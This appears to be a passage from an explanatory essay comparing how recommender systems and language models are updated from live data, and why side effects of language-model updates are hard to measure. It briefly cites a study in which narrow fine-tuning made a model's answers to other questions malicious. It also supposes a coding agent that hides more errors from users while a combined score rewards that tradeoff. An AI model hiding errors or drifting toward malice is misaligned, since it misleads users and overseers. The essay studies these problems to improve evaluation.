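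Kuaishou's system also trains on a live stream. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it handles about a quarter of the requests in the company's main apps. For 1% of users, a separate service generates 512 possible recommendations per user, and a reward model scores them for reinforcement learning. That service receives new weights every 1,000 training steps, which keeps the training data close to on-policy. Users may get new models at a different interval. *OneLoc* (2025), on Kuaishou's recommender for local shops and services, also describes training on a stream of user logs and periodically updating the live service. Yandex's Sona also represents items by codes, and it shows that such a model can be updated every ten minutes.

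A generative recommender can produce a sequence of codes that belongs to no video. This problem is new to recommenders, because a ranking model only scores videos that exist. It happened in less than 5% of cases at YouTube. OneRec uses three codes per video, with at least 8,192 choices for each, so there are about 550 billion possible sequences and far fewer videos.

Reinforcement learning made invalid sequences much more common at Kuaishou. According to its engineers, lowering the probability of a badly rated video shifts most of that probability to the output that was already most likely. Other valid codes can then become as unlikely as invalid ones, and the model can no longer distinguish the two. *RL's Razor* found that penalties for wrong answers made little difference. Kuaishou's result qualifies that finding, because the paper's tests measured old skills and not valid output. To fix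 this, Kuaishou adds a reward for valid sequences and leaves invalid ones out of that calculation. Leaving them out is safer here than it was with Cursor's invalid tool calls, because a valid sequence always gets a higher reward than a discarded one.

YouTube's engineers also found that the best method for generating recommendations, which keeps the most probable sequences at each step, made them less varied. These side effects are limited to the task of recommending videos. A recommender that outputs only video codes can't give a user bad medical advice, though it can recommend a video that does.

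### One prediction to check, or many kinds of conduct

A click model is easier to check than a language model because it predicts whether someone will click, and the result is soon known. If it predicts a 2% chance of a click for each of 100,000 ad showings, about 2,000 of them should get clicks. Every showing produces a prediction and an outcome, and the logistic loss measures every error in the same unit. This is why progressive validation works so well for ads.

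A language model also has a training loss, usually based on how well it predicts the next token, and a policy has an average reward. An engineer can plot either one every hour. But for the model that Betley and colleagues trained, a plot of the training loss would have shown only that the model was getting better at its assigned task, even as its answers to other questions were becoming malicious.

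Measuring an update's other effects on a language model takes separate tests. Lin and colleagues had to test new facts, old facts and other skills to compare three training methods, and Shenfeld and colleagues used six benchmarks that mostly measure skills. A test of conduct would also need questions about honesty, dangerous requests and many other matters, in more than one format. Someone then has to judge the answers, because there is no equivalent of a click to show whether a chatbot's reply was good.

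The results also have no natural common unit. Suppose an update makes a coding agent finish 2% more tasks but hide 0.1% more errors from the user. To combine the two in one score, the company has to decide how many finished tasks make up for one hidden error. The training program will then accept any tradeoff that raises the score, including ones the company didn't think of.

Recommenders have some of this difficulty too. In YouTube's comparison, people clicked long videos from PLUM 42% more often than those from the older model and watched a larger fraction of each one, but spent 28% less time on each. Whether that is an improvement depends on YouTube's goals. Kuaishou's engineers count hundreds of competing goals among users, creators and the company. But recommender systems at least record clicks and viewing times automatically, and can compare each with a prediction.

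The KL divergence comes closest to a general warning signal for language models. A developer can measure it on the new training task without data from old tasks, and could compare every update with a fixed older checkpoint as well as with the previous checkpoint. A sudden rise would be a reason to hold an update back for more tests. But the KL divergence measures only the size of a change, and removing a bad habit could move the model's answers as far as acquiring one.
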